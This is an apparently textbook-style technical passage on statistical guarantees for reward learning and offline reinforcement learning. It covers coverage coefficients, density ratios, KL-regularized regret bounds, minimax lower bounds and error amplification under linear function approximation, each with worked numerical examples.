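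The margin condition is strict. Any class containing a reward function that scores all responses equally violates it, including the linear class of Zhu and colleagues, where setting every weight to zero gives such a function. Even when the condition holds, the difference in fit between candidates can be tiny if the reference policy rarely produces the responses on which they disagree. The exponential decay then requires a lot of data to become useful.

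Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate this delay for their model with one good output and K bad ones. They assume that labeling an output corrects only that output's score. If the labeled outputs are sampled from the reference policy, which produces bad outputs with total probability ε, the failure persists until the number of labels is of order (K/ε)·log K.

With ε = 0.01, K = 1,000, an overestimate of γ = 0.5 and an optimization pressure of β = 20, each bad output has a 1 in 100,000 chance of receiving any given label. The other 99 percent of labels go to the good output, which the reward model already scores correctly. After 100,000 labels, about 368 bad outputs remain unlabeled, and optimization makes them 99 percent of the policy's output. After 500,000 labels, only about seven remain, but they still make up roughly 60 percent. After a million labels, there is a 96 percent chance that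 none remain, in which case regret is practically zero.

A reward model that generalizes well could do much better, since one label might correct its scores for many similar outputs. But even if one label corrected the scores for every bad output, the developer would first have to find a bad output to label. If a fraction ε of the source's outputs are bad, that would take about 1/ε labels on average, or a million when ε = 0.000001.

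## What must the data cover for low error to guarantee low regret?

Low expected error guarantees low regret if the data distribution D gives enough weight to the inputs that the best policy and the learned policy visit. The weight needed depends on the density ratio between each policy and D. If a policy visits some inputs a hundred times as often as they occur in D, the reward model's expected error under that policy can be a hundred times its expected error under D.

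### A bound that needs no coverage

When each episode has one decision, the earlier bound of 2Hδ becomes 2δ, so regret is at most twice the worst-case error. No smaller multiple of that error bounds regret in every case. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model scores them at 0.5 and 0.501. No score is off by more than 0.101, but the policy that maximizes the score picks the second response, for a regret of 0.2.

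This bound holds for any D, but one badly scored output can make it useless. In the example with rare bad outputs, the reward model overrates each bad output by 1.5, so the bound is 3, although regret can't exceed 1. The bound would be 3 whether bad outputs made up half of D or one millionth of it. A bound based on the expected error can be tighter.

### From error on the data to error under a policy

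Write e(x, y) for the absolute error |R̂(x, y) − R(x, y)|. The average error under a policy π is a sum weighted by the policy's visits. Multiplying and dividing each term by D(x, y) turns it into a sum weighted by the data:

E_{d^π}[e] = Σ d^π(x, y)·e(x, y) = Σ D(x, y) · [d^π(x, y)/D(x, y)] · e(x, y) ≤ C_π · E_D[e]

C_π = max_{x,y} d^π(x, y)/D(x, y)

This step is called a *change of measure*, and C_π is the policy's concentrability coefficient. If the policy visits an input that never occurs in D, C_π is infinite and the bound gives no information.

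If D consists of the reference policy's responses to the same prompts that the new policy will face, the prompt frequencies cancel and the density ratio is π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). If the prompts differ, this ratio is also multiplied by how much more or less frequent each prompt is in later use than in D. For example, the factor is 10 for a type of prompt that makes up 1 percent of the labeled data and 10 percent of later use.

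In the same example, bad outputs make up 1 percent of D and the expected error is 0.015. A policy that produces only bad outputs, in the same relative proportions as D, has a coefficient of 100. Its average error is therefore at most 100 × 0.015 = 1.5. The actual average is also 1.5, because all the reward model's error is on bad outputs, where the density ratio is largest. If the reward model were off by 0.015 on every output, the policy's average error would be 0.015, and the bound would be 100 times that.

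Applying the change of measure to both terms of the earlier regret decomposition gives, for a policy that maximizes return under R̂,

regret ≤ H · (C_{π*} + C_{π̂}) · E_D[e]

If the coefficients are finite, a small enough expected error therefore guarantees low regret. For example, if H = 1 and neither coefficient exceeds 10, an expected error of 0.005 keeps regret to at most 0.1.

However, no single error threshold guarantees low regret for every data distribution. Let bad outputs make up a fraction ε of D. The expected error is then 1.5ε, which falls below any threshold if ε is small enough. But the coefficient of a policy that produces only bad outputs is 1/ε, so its average error remains 1.5 and its regret remains 1. An expected error of 0.001 therefore doesn't rule out high regret unless we also know something about the density ratios.

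### Squared errors and average density ratios

Many training methods control the squared error instead of the absolute error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the average squares of its factors, gives a bound for this case. Write w for the density ratio π/π_ref and let D be the reference policy's output. Then

E_π[e] = E_D[w·e] ≤ √(E_D[w²]) · √(E_D[e²]) = √(E_π[π/π_ref]) · √(E_D[e²])

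The last step works because weighting by D and multiplying by w is the same as weighting by π. Huang and colleagues use E_π[π/π_ref], the average density ratio over the policy's own responses, as their coverage coefficient.

For the policy that produces only bad outputs, the density ratio is always 100 and the mean squared error under D is 0.0225. The bound is √(100 × 0.0225) = 1.5, which is again exact.

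The average ratio cannot exceed the largest ratio, and it is often far smaller. Suppose a policy behaves like π_ref except that it gives one response with probability one in a thousand, while π_ref gives it with probability one in ten million. The largest ratio is 10,000, but the average is about 11. If the root-mean-square error under D is 0.01, the bound is 0.033 with the average ratio and 1 with the largest ratio.

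These coefficients affect how much data a guarantee requires. If the root-mean-square error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, the regret bound is proportional to √(C/n), where C is the coefficient. A coefficient 100 times larger then requires 100 times as many labels for the same guarantee.

A developer can try to estimate the average ratio by sampling responses from the new policy and computing their probabilities under both models. But in the example, the rare response contributes about 10 of the average ratio of 11, and a sample of 100 responses has a 90 percent chance of missing it. In decision processes with many steps, Jiang and Xie note that a policy's coefficient is usually unavailable because its occupancy depends on unknown transition probabilities.

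### Which policies must the data cover?

The regret bound contains the coefficients of two policies, and the coefficient of the learned policy π̂ is unknown until training ends. To get a guarantee in advance, theorists replace it with the largest coefficient of any policy that training might produce. *All-policy* coverage is the requirement that this maximum be finite.

All-policy coverage is the older condition. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, credits concentrability to Rémi Munos's 2003 work. As the paper defines it, concentrability requires a single constant to bound the density ratio for every state-action distribution that some policy can produce at some step. This includes policies that change their rule from step to step, so the data must cover every reachable state.

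*Single-policy* coverage requires a finite coefficient only for one comparison policy, usually the best one. Rashidinejad and colleagues build their theory on this condition. In a bandit, the best policy's coefficient is 1/D(a*), where a* is the best action. The coefficient is 1 when the data contain only the best action, as when an expert supplied every example, and it rises as other actions make up more of the data.

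The two conditions can have very different coefficients. In the model with rare bad outputs, the best policy always gives the good output, which makes up 99 percent of D, so its coefficient is 1.01. The all-policy coefficient comes from a policy that always gives the same bad output. If 1,000 bad outputs equally share the remaining 1 percent of D, this coefficient is 100,000.

Algorithms that fit a model and then maximize it generally need all-policy coverage. Jiang and Xie show this for *fitted Q-iteration*, which repeatedly estimates long-run reward by regression and then takes the highest-valued action. Huang and colleagues report that the guarantees for PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, also depend on all-policy coverage. The result they cite, by Zhu and colleagues, is for a simplified class of policies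 with linear features.

Pessimistic algorithms need only single-policy coverage, and they can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even one that isn't the best. Single-policy coverage isn't enough for a greedy algorithm. In one bandit, choosing the action with the highest observed average fails at every dataset size, even though the best action's coefficient is at most 1.1.

For some problems, no dataset provides good all-policy coverage. Jiang and Xie describe a process that branches like a tree, so that every sequence of choices leads somewhere different. With two choices at each of 20 steps, there are about a million complete paths. Their probabilities under D add up to at most one, so at least one path has a probability of a millionth or less, and a policy that always follows it has a density ratio of at least a million. But if the transition probabilities have a suitable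 low-rank structure with d factors, some data distribution keeps the all-policy coefficient below d times the number of actions, however many states there are.

### Density ratios grow with length

Text generation branches like a tree, because each sequence of tokens is a different text. The density ratio of a whole response is the product of the ratios of its tokens:

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = Π_i π(y_i | x, y_{<i}) / π_ref(y_i | x, y_{<i})

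Here y_i is the i-th token and y_{<i} is the text before it. If the new policy makes each token of a response 1.1 times as likely as before, a response of 200 tokens becomes 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, times as likely. With a coefficient that large, the change-of-measure bound guarantees an average error below 0.1 only if the expected error is below about 0.0000000005. If each token becomes 1.01 times as likely instead, the 200-token response becomes about 7 times as likely.

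The average ratio grows more slowly with response length than the largest one, but it still grows exponentially. Suppose that at each of 200 positions the reference policy chooses between two words with equal probability, and the new policy chooses the first with probability 0.6. The largest ratio is 1.2 per position, or about 7 quadrillion for the whole response. The average ratio is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04 per position, or about 2,550 for the whole response. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the policy's average error could be up to about 50 times the root-mean-square error on the data.

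Longer episodes don't always cause this growth. Jiang and Xie describe a process with one state and two actions. If D comes from choosing actions at random, a policy that always takes the first action has a density ratio of 2 at any horizon, but its sequence of 20 actions is about a million times as likely as under random choice. *Importance sampling*, which estimates a policy's return by reweighting whole recorded episodes, depends on the larger ratio. Methods that use the state can combine data from all the episodes that pass through it, so they depend only on the smaller one.

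A language model gets no such help if we treat each text as a separate state, because different texts never lead back to the same one. But the reward model can still be right about the new responses despite these enormous ratios. For example, a policy that learns to write in short sentences may produce texts that have tiny probabilities under π_ref but that the reward model scores correctly. The density-ratio bounds must allow for any pattern of errors, including one in which every error falls on the texts that became more common. A bound can be tighter if the reward model can make only certain patterns of errors.

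### Covering features instead of outputs

Linear reward models show how this works. In the notation used earlier for the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the signed error on any response is v·φ(x, y), with v = θ̂ − θ*, so an error in one weight affects every response that has the corresponding feature. Let Σ_D be the average of φφᵀ over the data, and Σ_π its average over the policy's responses. Then

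E_π[e²] = vᵀΣ_π v ≤ C_φ · vᵀΣ_D v = C_φ · E_D[e²]

C_φ = max_v (vᵀΣ_π v)/(vᵀΣ_D v)

C_φ measures *feature coverage*. Jiang and Xie point out that it can be finite even when the density ratio is infinite, because the data only need to cover the directions in feature space that the policy uses.

Suppose D contains two responses in equal proportions, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a policy always gives a third response, with features (1, 1), that never appears in D. The policy's density ratio is infinite, but C_φ is 4 because the two responses in D provide information about both weights. The reward model's root-mean-square error on the policy's responses is therefore at most twice that on D.

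If every response has its own separate feature, labels on one response give no information about another, and C_φ equals the ordinary concentrability coefficient. Another common version of feature coverage requires Σ_D to have no eigenvalue close to zero, and this requirement covers all policies at once. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe this condition as strictly weaker than concentrability.

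For comparisons, the difference between two responses' features replaces φ, which gives the Σ_D defined earlier for preference data. In the four-action problem of Zhu and colleagues, only one of the n comparisons provided information about the weight that decides between a₁ and a₄, so the feature-coverage coefficient for that choice is n. The bound therefore multiplies the root-mean-square error by √n, which exactly cancels its 1/√n decline.

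An even weaker condition is enough if we need only a policy's average signed error. Errors of opposite sign then cancel, so the data need to cover only the policy's average features. Suppose D contains only a response with features (1, 0), and a comparison policy picks responses with features (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally often. D provides no information about the second weight, but an error in that weight raises one response's score as much as it lowers the other's. The policy's average signed error therefore equals the error on D.

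Jiang and Xie use this condition to show that the Cauchy–Schwarz step can be loose. The condition helps most when the comparison policy is chosen without regard to the errors. A greedy policy would choose whichever of the two responses scored higher because of the faulty weight, so the errors would no longer cancel.

The guarantee from feature coverage also assumes that the true reward is linear in the chosen features. If people care about whether a medical summary is accurate and no feature reflects accuracy, the error no longer has the form v·φ. The data can then cover every feature direction, and R̂ can still be wrong about the responses that optimization makes more likely.

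### A bound for policies trained with a KL penalty

All-policy coverage allows for policies that KL-regularized training would never produce. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound that considers only the policies lying between the one trained on R̂ and the one that training on R would produce. They measure performance with the KL penalty included:

J_β(π) = E_π[R] − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy that maximizes J_β is π_R ∝ π_ref·exp(βR), while training on the reward model gives π_R̂ ∝ π_ref·exp(βR̂). For a single prompt, their theorem is

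J_β(π_R) − J_β(π_R̂) ≤ (β/2) · C_path · Var_D(R − R̂)

Let π_t be the policy obtained by optimizing against the mixed reward R_t = (1 − t)·R̂ + t·R, so that the policy moves from π_R̂ to π_R as t goes from 0 to 1. The *coverage factor* C_path is the largest density ratio to D that any of these policies has on any output. The bound uses the variance of the error instead of its mean square because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the policy.

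The proof first shows that the KL-regularized regret equals KL(π_R̂ ‖ π_R)/β. This divergence depends on how much the error varies at each point along the path:

KL(π_R̂ ‖ π_R) = β² · ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · Var_{π_t}(R − R̂) dt

A change of measure bounds each variance under π_t by C_path times the variance under D. The remaining integral of 1 − t is 1/2, which gives the theorem.

The model with rare bad outputs illustrates how tight the bound is. When ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, the error variance under D is 0.0223.

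| Pressure β | Coverage factor | Bound | Actual KL-regularized regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 99.6 | 22 | 1.22 |

The bound is informative at low pressure but far too high at β = 20. The proof uses 99.6 × 0.0223, or about 2.2, as the variance of the error under every policy on the path. But with only two outcomes, whose errors differ by 1.5, the variance can't exceed 0.56. It is much smaller still for most policies on this path, because they produce almost only good outputs or almost only bad ones.

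Considering only the path makes a large difference to coverage. With 1,000 bad outputs, the all-policy coefficient is 100,000, but the coverage factor along the path can't exceed 100 at any optimization pressure. This is because the reward model gives all the bad outputs the same score, so optimization never favors one over another.

Raising β reduces the regret that the penalty causes, but it also increases the theorem's β/2 factor and can increase its coverage factor. A developer who wants to guarantee low regret therefore needs an error variance small enough for the β they will use.

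The theorem holds for any D that includes every output of the reference policy, so a developer can also improve the guarantee by choosing what to label. If bad outputs made up half of the labeled data, spread evenly over the 1,000 kinds, the coverage factor could not exceed 2. The same reward model would then have an expected error of 0.75 instead of 0.015, and the developer would find the problem with an ordinary accuracy test before optimizing.

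## What can no algorithm do when the data leave actions out?

Greedy algorithms can fail on datasets from which other algorithms would learn a good policy. A *minimax lower bound* covers every algorithm at once. For a given class of problems, it is a lower limit on

min over algorithms of ( max over problems in the class of E[regret] )

where the average is over random datasets. For each algorithm, we find the problem in the class on which it does worst, and then we pick the algorithm whose worst case is mildest. If even that algorithm has an expected regret of 0.25 on some problem, no algorithm can guarantee less. An algorithm may still do well on a particular problem, for example by guessing correctly.

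### Two problems with identical data

Suppose a bandit has two actions, a₁ and a₂. Action a₁ always gives a reward of 1/2, and all N observations in the dataset are of a₁. Consider two versions of this bandit that differ only in the reward of a₂, which is always 0 in the poor version and always 1 in the rich version.

Both versions produce the same dataset, N records of a₁ paying 1/2. An algorithm has only the dataset to go on, so it chooses a₂ with the same probability q in both. In the poor version, choosing a₂ loses 1/2, and in the rich version, choosing a₁ loses 1/2. Therefore

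regret in the poor version = q/2

regret in the rich version = (1 − q)/2

An algorithm's regrets in the two versions add up to 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. This holds for any N, so more observations of a₁ would not help. Choosing by coin flip gives a regret of exactly 1/4 in both versions, which is the lowest worst-case regret any algorithm can achieve.

A reward model that scores a₁ at 1/2 has an expected error of zero under the data distribution D, whatever score it gives a₂. If it scores a₂ above 1/2, the greedy policy is optimal in the rich version and loses 1/2 in the poor one. No test on examples from D can distinguish the two versions.

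In the rich version, the best policy's concentrability coefficient C* is infinite because D never contains a₂. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that consistent policy improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. Some improvement may still be possible among the actions in the data. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) proves a regret bound for datasets with any coverage. The bound includes a constant term, the gap between the best policy and the best policy the data support. In the two-action example, this gap is 0 in the poor version and 1/2 in the rich one, and more data from D cannot reduce it.

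### Actions that the data rarely contain

Suppose that a₂ makes up a share 1/C* of D. The chance that N observations include no a₂ is (1 − 1/C*)^N, which is 37 percent for C* = 100 and N = 100. When that happens, the two versions again look identical, so no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below 0.37 × 1/4, or about 0.09. With N = 10,000, the data almost certainly include a₂, and a single observation of it shows whether its reward is 0 or 1.

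The problem remains hard with more data if the two versions are more alike. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1. Action a₁ gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, while a₂ does so with probability 1/2 − δ in the poor version and 1/2 + δ in the rich one. The dataset contains about N/C* observations of a₂, so their average has a standard deviation of about ½·√(C*/N). If δ is no larger than this, noise often hides the difference between the versions.

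Rashidinejad and colleagues turn this into a proof by *Le Cam's two-point method*, which bounds how well any rule can tell two versions apart. It gives

worst-case expected regret ≥ (δ/4) · exp(−KL)

where KL is the divergence between the distributions of the whole dataset in the two versions. Only observations of a₂ contribute to it, each adding about 8δ², so KL is about 8δ²N/C*. Choosing δ in proportion to √(C*/N) keeps the exponential factor constant as N grows, and the regret is then proportional to δ. For C* ≥ 2, the result is

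worst-case expected regret ≳ min(1, √(C*/N))

Here ≳ means "at least, up to a constant factor", and N is the number of observations. The bound is for the class of bandits in which the best policy's coefficient is at most C*.

With C* = 100, the class contains every bandit whose best action makes up at least 1 percent of the data. For N = 100 the formula gives √(100/100) = 1, as large as the whole range of rewards. For N = 10,000 it gives √(100/10,000) = 0.1, and reaching 0.01 takes a million observations.

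These figures are orders of magnitude, and the actual losses can be much smaller. Suppose N = 10,000 and a₂ gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.46 or 0.54. With about 100 observations of a₂, the natural rule is to choose it if its average reward exceeds 1/2. This rule is wrong about 21 percent of the time and loses 0.04 when it is wrong, for an expected regret of about 0.0085. The formula is more useful for showing how regret scales with the amount of data, which must quadruple to halve the regret. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that a pessimistic algorithm achieves the same scaling up to a logarithmic factor, so the bound cannot be much improved.

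The condition C* ≥ 2 matters because when C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of D. An algorithm that knows this can ignore the rewards and choose the most frequent action. In the earlier bandit with 125 million actions, where the greedy rule almost always failed, choosing the most frequent of the 500 recorded actions would almost certainly have found the best one. But when the best action makes up less than half of D, a worse action can be the most frequent, however large the dataset.

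### Many prompts with unrelated rewards

In a contextual bandit with S prompts, C* is the largest ratio, over prompts, of a prompt's frequency in use to the share of D made up of that prompt with its best response. For S ≥ 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that

worst-case expected regret ≳ min( 1, √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N )

The class includes problems in which labels for one prompt provide no information about the rewards for any other. The algorithm must then solve S separate two-version problems with only about N/(S·C*) observations of each rare response. The table shows the orders of magnitude for C* = 100, using the bandit formula for S = 1.

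| Prompts S | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

With 100 prompts and 10,000 labels, the data contain about one observation of each rare response, which is why the formula still gives 1.

The term S/N remains even when C* = 1, meaning an expert chose the best response every time, because the dataset can miss some prompts. Suppose one common prompt makes up 90 percent of use, and 1,000 rare prompts share the rest equally. Each rare prompt makes up 1 in 10,000 uses, so a dataset of 10,000 examples has a 37 percent chance of missing it. About 3.7 percent of later use will therefore involve prompts for which the algorithm has never seen the best response.

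The factor C* − 1 shows that a few ambiguous prompts are enough to cause regret. For C* between 1 and 2, the hard problems in the proof have one state with only one action and a group of other states that together make up a share C* − 1 of use. In that group, the data contain two actions equally often, and either could be the better one. A C* below 2 no longer guarantees that the most frequent action is the best one, as it did with a single state. Suppose C* = 1.1, and just under 10 percent of use falls on a prompt for which the data contain a bad response slightly more often than the good one. Choosing the most frequent response is then wrong on that prompt even with unlimited data, and regret is just under 0.1 if the bad response earns 0 and the good one earns 1.

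### When every step needs the right action

For problems with many steps, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives a minimax rate of √(H³SC*/n), where n is the number of episodes and H the horizon. This rate grows polynomially with H if C* stays fixed, but C* can itself grow exponentially with H.

In these lower bounds, the data distribution is part of the worst-case problem. A developer might hope to do better by choosing a good *logging policy*, the policy that generates the dataset. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much data the best such choice requires. The developer must choose the logging policy before learning anything about the environment and cannot change it during collection. To guarantee a regret below ε with high probability,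 any algorithm then needs a number of episodes of order

A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

where A is the number of actions in each state and S the number of states.

The proof uses a chain of H states followed by a possible reward. In each state, only one of the A actions leads to the next state, and the others lead to a dead end with no reward. In the worst case, the correct action in each state is the one the logging policy chooses least often, with probability at most 1/A. A logged episode therefore takes all H correct actions with probability at most A^−H.

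The last correct action gives a noisy reward with a mean of +2ε in one version of the chain and −2ε in the other. The best policy follows the chain in the positive version and avoids its end in the negative version. The versions are otherwise identical, so an algorithm can tell them apart only from episodes that complete the chain.

With A = 2, H = 30 and at least 31 states, A^H is 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. The chance that a million episodes include even one complete passage is at most about 0.1 percent. Even one passage would not be enough, because the reward is noisy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the proof shows that 21 billion episodes cannot guarantee regret below 0.1 with 95 percent probability.

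The best logging policy against this worst case chooses all actions equally often. If the policy chose one of two actions 90 percent of the time in every state, the worst-case chain would require the other action at every step, and an episode would complete the chain with probability 0.1³⁰.

Xiao and colleagues also prove a nearly matching upper bound for uniform logging. In the first t steps, a policy can be at most A^t times as likely as random choice to follow any given path, so A^H episodes suffice, up to polynomial factors. When the horizon is longer than the number of states, they cap the density ratio at A^S instead, but this cap fails if a policy must repeat an action in the same state. Suppose an agent stays in a room only while it keeps pressing a button. A policy that always presses is certain to press ten times in a row, while random choice between two actions does so with probability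 1/1,024. The ratio is therefore 1,024, but the claimed cap for two states and two actions is 4. The lower bound doesn't rely on this cap.

#### Starting from a nearly optimal policy

Xiao and colleagues prove that learning can require exponentially many episodes even when the data come from a good policy. This matters because developers rarely start from random behavior. On the chain, a logging policy that almost always reaches a dead end earns about 0, while the best policy earns at most 2ε. The logging policy is thus within 2ε of optimal, but its data almost never include the end of the chain, so reducing its regret from 2ε to ε still takes exponentially many episodes.

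With ε = 0.05, a developer who can tolerate a regret of 0.1 can keep the logging policy and needs no further data. The result applies when the developer wants to halve that regret and the remaining reward can be reached only through a long sequence of unusual actions. It doesn't rule out improvements that need little data and stay closer to the logging policy's behavior.

#### Collecting data actively

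A learner that can change its behavior between episodes can respond to a dead end by trying the other action at that point in the next episode. In the same chain, with two actions and 30 states, it makes at most 30 mistakes before it can reach the end every time. For ε = 0.1, about 70 more episodes are then enough to determine with 95 percent confidence whether the final reward is positive or negative. Active collection therefore takes about 100 episodes, compared with more than 21 billion for passive collection.

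Most environments are less orderly than this chain, but the number of episodes active learning needs still grows polynomially. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives the minimax number as SAH³/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For S = 31, A = 2 and H = 30, this is about 1.7 million/ε², compared with 1.07 billion/ε² for passive collection. Doubling the chain's length, with S = 61 and H = 60, raises the active figure about sixteenfold, to 26 million/ε², and the passive figure to about 1.2 billion billion/ε².

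An active learner can also explore before anyone has specified a reward. According to the same survey, this requires more samples by a factor of S in problems with finitely many states, and the resulting dataset can be used to plan for any reward chosen later. The exponential sample requirement therefore comes from collecting data with a policy that cannot adapt to earlier observations, not from learning from a fixed dataset.

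Xiao and colleagues point out that the number of samples needed is also polynomial if a simulator lets the developer sample any state and action directly. The developer can then start at the end of the chain and observe the reward without going through the earlier states.

### What this means for reward learning

The two-version argument also applies to human comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if no comparison includes a particular response, changing that response's true reward does not change the distribution of labels. No method of fitting a reward model can therefore recover that reward without further assumptions.

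Comparison data can also have a gap even when they include every response. Suppose labelers compare short answers only with short answers and long answers only with long answers. Adding 5 to the true reward of every long answer would change none of the label probabilities. A developer could learn from the data which short answer is best and which long answer is best, but not which of the two is better. To choose between them, the developer needs comparisons or an assumption to link the two groups.

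*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a minimax lower bound for learning from n comparisons of responses sampled from a fixed base policy. For d separate responses, any algorithm's total error in the learned parameters is at least of order d·√(C/n) in the worst case, where C measures how poorly the base policy may cover the target policy. The same √(C/n) factor appeared for bandits with observed rewards.

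Learning is hard when the base policy strongly favors one response but the target policy is nearly uniform. If the base policy gives that response 99 percent of the time, about 98 percent of the sampled pairs contain it twice, and a labeler's choice between two copies provides no information. Kim and colleagues contrast this case with a learner that collects new comparisons from each updated policy and needs far fewer comparisons to reach high accuracy.

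The exponential number of samples required in the chain applies less directly to language models. A model that must produce 30 particular tokens in a row faces a similar chain, and random sampling may never produce the complete text. But a developer can write that text and ask people to judge it, which resembles starting a simulator at the end of the chain. The developer still has to know which of exponentially many texts to write. An agent in the physical world often has no such shortcut, because it must reach a situation before anyone can observe what happens there.

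Reward models would be useless if the rewards of different responses were unrelated, since almost every response they score is new. They rely on structure, such as a reward that is linear in known features. In the earlier example with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the rewards of the first two responses determine the reward of the third. The two-version argument then fails, because changing the third reward would also change at least one reward in the data. The argument still works for a response with a feature that no labeled response has.

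The inputs must also share features. Xiao and colleagues show that the exponential lower bound still holds for linear value functions, with the number of features d replacing the number of states. Their chain is an example, because giving every state its own feature makes any function linear, but data from one state don't help estimate the value of another. In problems with many steps, even data that cover all the features can be insufficient.

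The dataset cannot be used to confirm that the assumed structure extends to responses it leaves out. Suppose every labeled answer has fewer than 500 words, and people's approval rises steadily with length within that range. A linear reward model would fit these labels well and score a 5,000-word answer very highly. The labels would be the same whether people valued such an answer that much or found it unreadable.

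## Why can covered data still fail when decisions run over many steps?

When an episode has one decision, the learner needs to know the reward of each action, which the labels in the dataset measure directly. Over many steps, the learner also needs the long-run value of each action. If the data are records of single steps, no record shows that value, so the learner has to estimate it by combining many records. Several lower bounds show that this can take impractically many samples, even when the data meet coverage conditions under which a one-step learner would succeed.

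### Values and Bellman backups

The *value* Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following policy π until the episode ends. It equals the immediate reward plus the expected value of whatever comes next, a relation known as the *Bellman equation*:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + E_{s′}[Q^π(s′, π(s′))]

Here s′ is the next state and π(s′) the action the policy takes there. The best policy's value, written Q*, satisfies the same equation with the highest-valued action in place of π(s′):

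Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + E_{s′}[max_{a′} Q*(s′, a′)]

Putting an estimate f of the values into the right-hand side gives a new estimate, the *Bellman backup* of f. Fitted Q-iteration and similar algorithms begin at the last step, where the value is just the reward, and work backward. At each earlier step they fit a function to the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Using one estimate in the training target for another is called *bootstrapping*.

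A backup passes errors on but doesn't enlarge them. If the delivery robot overestimates the value of being in the corridor by 0.3, it also overestimates the value of entering the corridor by 0.3. So if every regression adds an error of at most δ on every state and action, the total error after H steps is at most Hδ. But errors can multiply when a regression that is accurate on the data has to extrapolate to a state the data leave out.

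*Realizability* means that the class of functions being fitted contains the true value function. *Bellman completeness* is a stronger condition, which requires the class to contain the backup of every function in it. Suppose state A gives a reward of 1 and leads to C, while B gives a reward of 0 and leads to D. Every function in the class assigns A and B the same value and assigns D twice the value of C. If the true values of C and D are 1 and 2, then A and B both have a true value of 2, so the class contains the true value function. But if noisy data lead to estimates of 1.1 for C and 2.2 for D, the backups are 2.1 for A and 2.2 for B, and no function in the class matches both.

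Adding functions to a function class makes realizability easier to satisfy but can break completeness, because the class must also contain the backup of each added function.

### Errors that grow at every step

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that the value of every policy is linear in d known features and that the data cover those features as evenly as possible. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D is then 1/d at every step, the highest possible when feature vectors have length at most 1. They prove that any algorithm still needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

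The construction has H levels, one per step. Each level has k = d/2 ordinary states and one special state, and the episode starts in the special state of level 1. In an ordinary state, action a₁ leads to the next level's special state, and action a₂ leads to the corresponding ordinary state in the next level. From a special state, both actions lead to the next special state. Ordinary states give no reward until the last level, where they give a reward of +1 or −1 with an average of r₀.

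Each action in an ordinary state has its own feature vector. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the k ordinary states' vectors for a₁, divided by √k to give it length 1. If a₁ has value v in all k ordinary states, a linear value function must give the special state the value k·v/√k = √k·v. The rewards in the special states are set so that this holds exactly.

One level earlier, a₁ leads to that special state, so a₁ is worth √k·v, and that level's own special state is worth √k times that, or k·v. The same factor applies at each earlier level, so r₀ grows to r₀·k^{H/2} by the start of the episode.

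The data contain both actions equally often in every ordinary state but include no special states. At the last level, the rewards in the data are +1 or −1 with mean r₀. The starting state is worth 0 in the version of the problem where r₀ is 0, and 1 in the version where r₀ is k^{−H/2}. The data from the two versions differ only in this mean, and detecting a mean as small as k^{−H/2} takes about 1/r₀² = k^H observations.

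With d = 10 and H = 20, there are 5 ordinary states per level and 120 states in all. The reward at the last level is +1 with probability 0.50000005 in one version and 0.5 in the other. Telling the two versions apart takes on the order of 5²⁰ samples, or about 95 trillion.

*Least-squares policy evaluation* fits a linear function at each level, working backward. Suppose the data contain a million observations at the last level. The estimate for the last special state then has a standard deviation of about 0.003. One level earlier, this estimate becomes the training target for a₁ in all five ordinary states. Their errors are identical, so they don't cancel in the sum, and the error for that level's special state is √5, or about 2.24, times as large. After 19 such multiplications, the standard deviation is about 14,000, although the true value is either 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues call this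 *geometric error amplification*. The estimate is right on average over many datasets, but any single estimate is useless, even if it is clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

The same difficulty affects the choice of a policy. Suppose the agent can take a sure reward of 0.5 at the start or enter the 20-level problem. Entering is right in only one of the two versions, and the wrong choice loses 0.5 of reward in either.

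The linear class here is realizable but not Bellman complete. For the result of a backup to stay linear, the reward in each special state would have to be √k − 1 times the estimated value of the next special state. That reward is fixed, so this holds only when the estimate is exactly right. According to earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite, a polynomial number of samples is enough when the class is complete and feature coverage is good.

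Data closer to the evaluated policy's behavior would also help. Wang and colleagues bound the squared error by a product with one factor for each step. Each factor measures how far the features at the policy's next step go beyond those in the data. Over 20 steps, the product is about 7 if every factor is 1.1, and again 95 trillion if every factor is 5.

One could blame the dataset, which leaves out the special states and so makes the policy's density ratio infinite. A single observation of the starting state would tell the two versions apart, since its reward is 0.55 in one and 0 in the other. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette (2020) points out that sampling all states and actions uniformly would make such small problems easy. He then constructs problems in which the learner needs a number of data points exponential in d, however they are chosen in advance,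 even if it sees the exact reward and transition probabilities at each point. These problems have no last step, and if each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the required number of points is of order 10^d.

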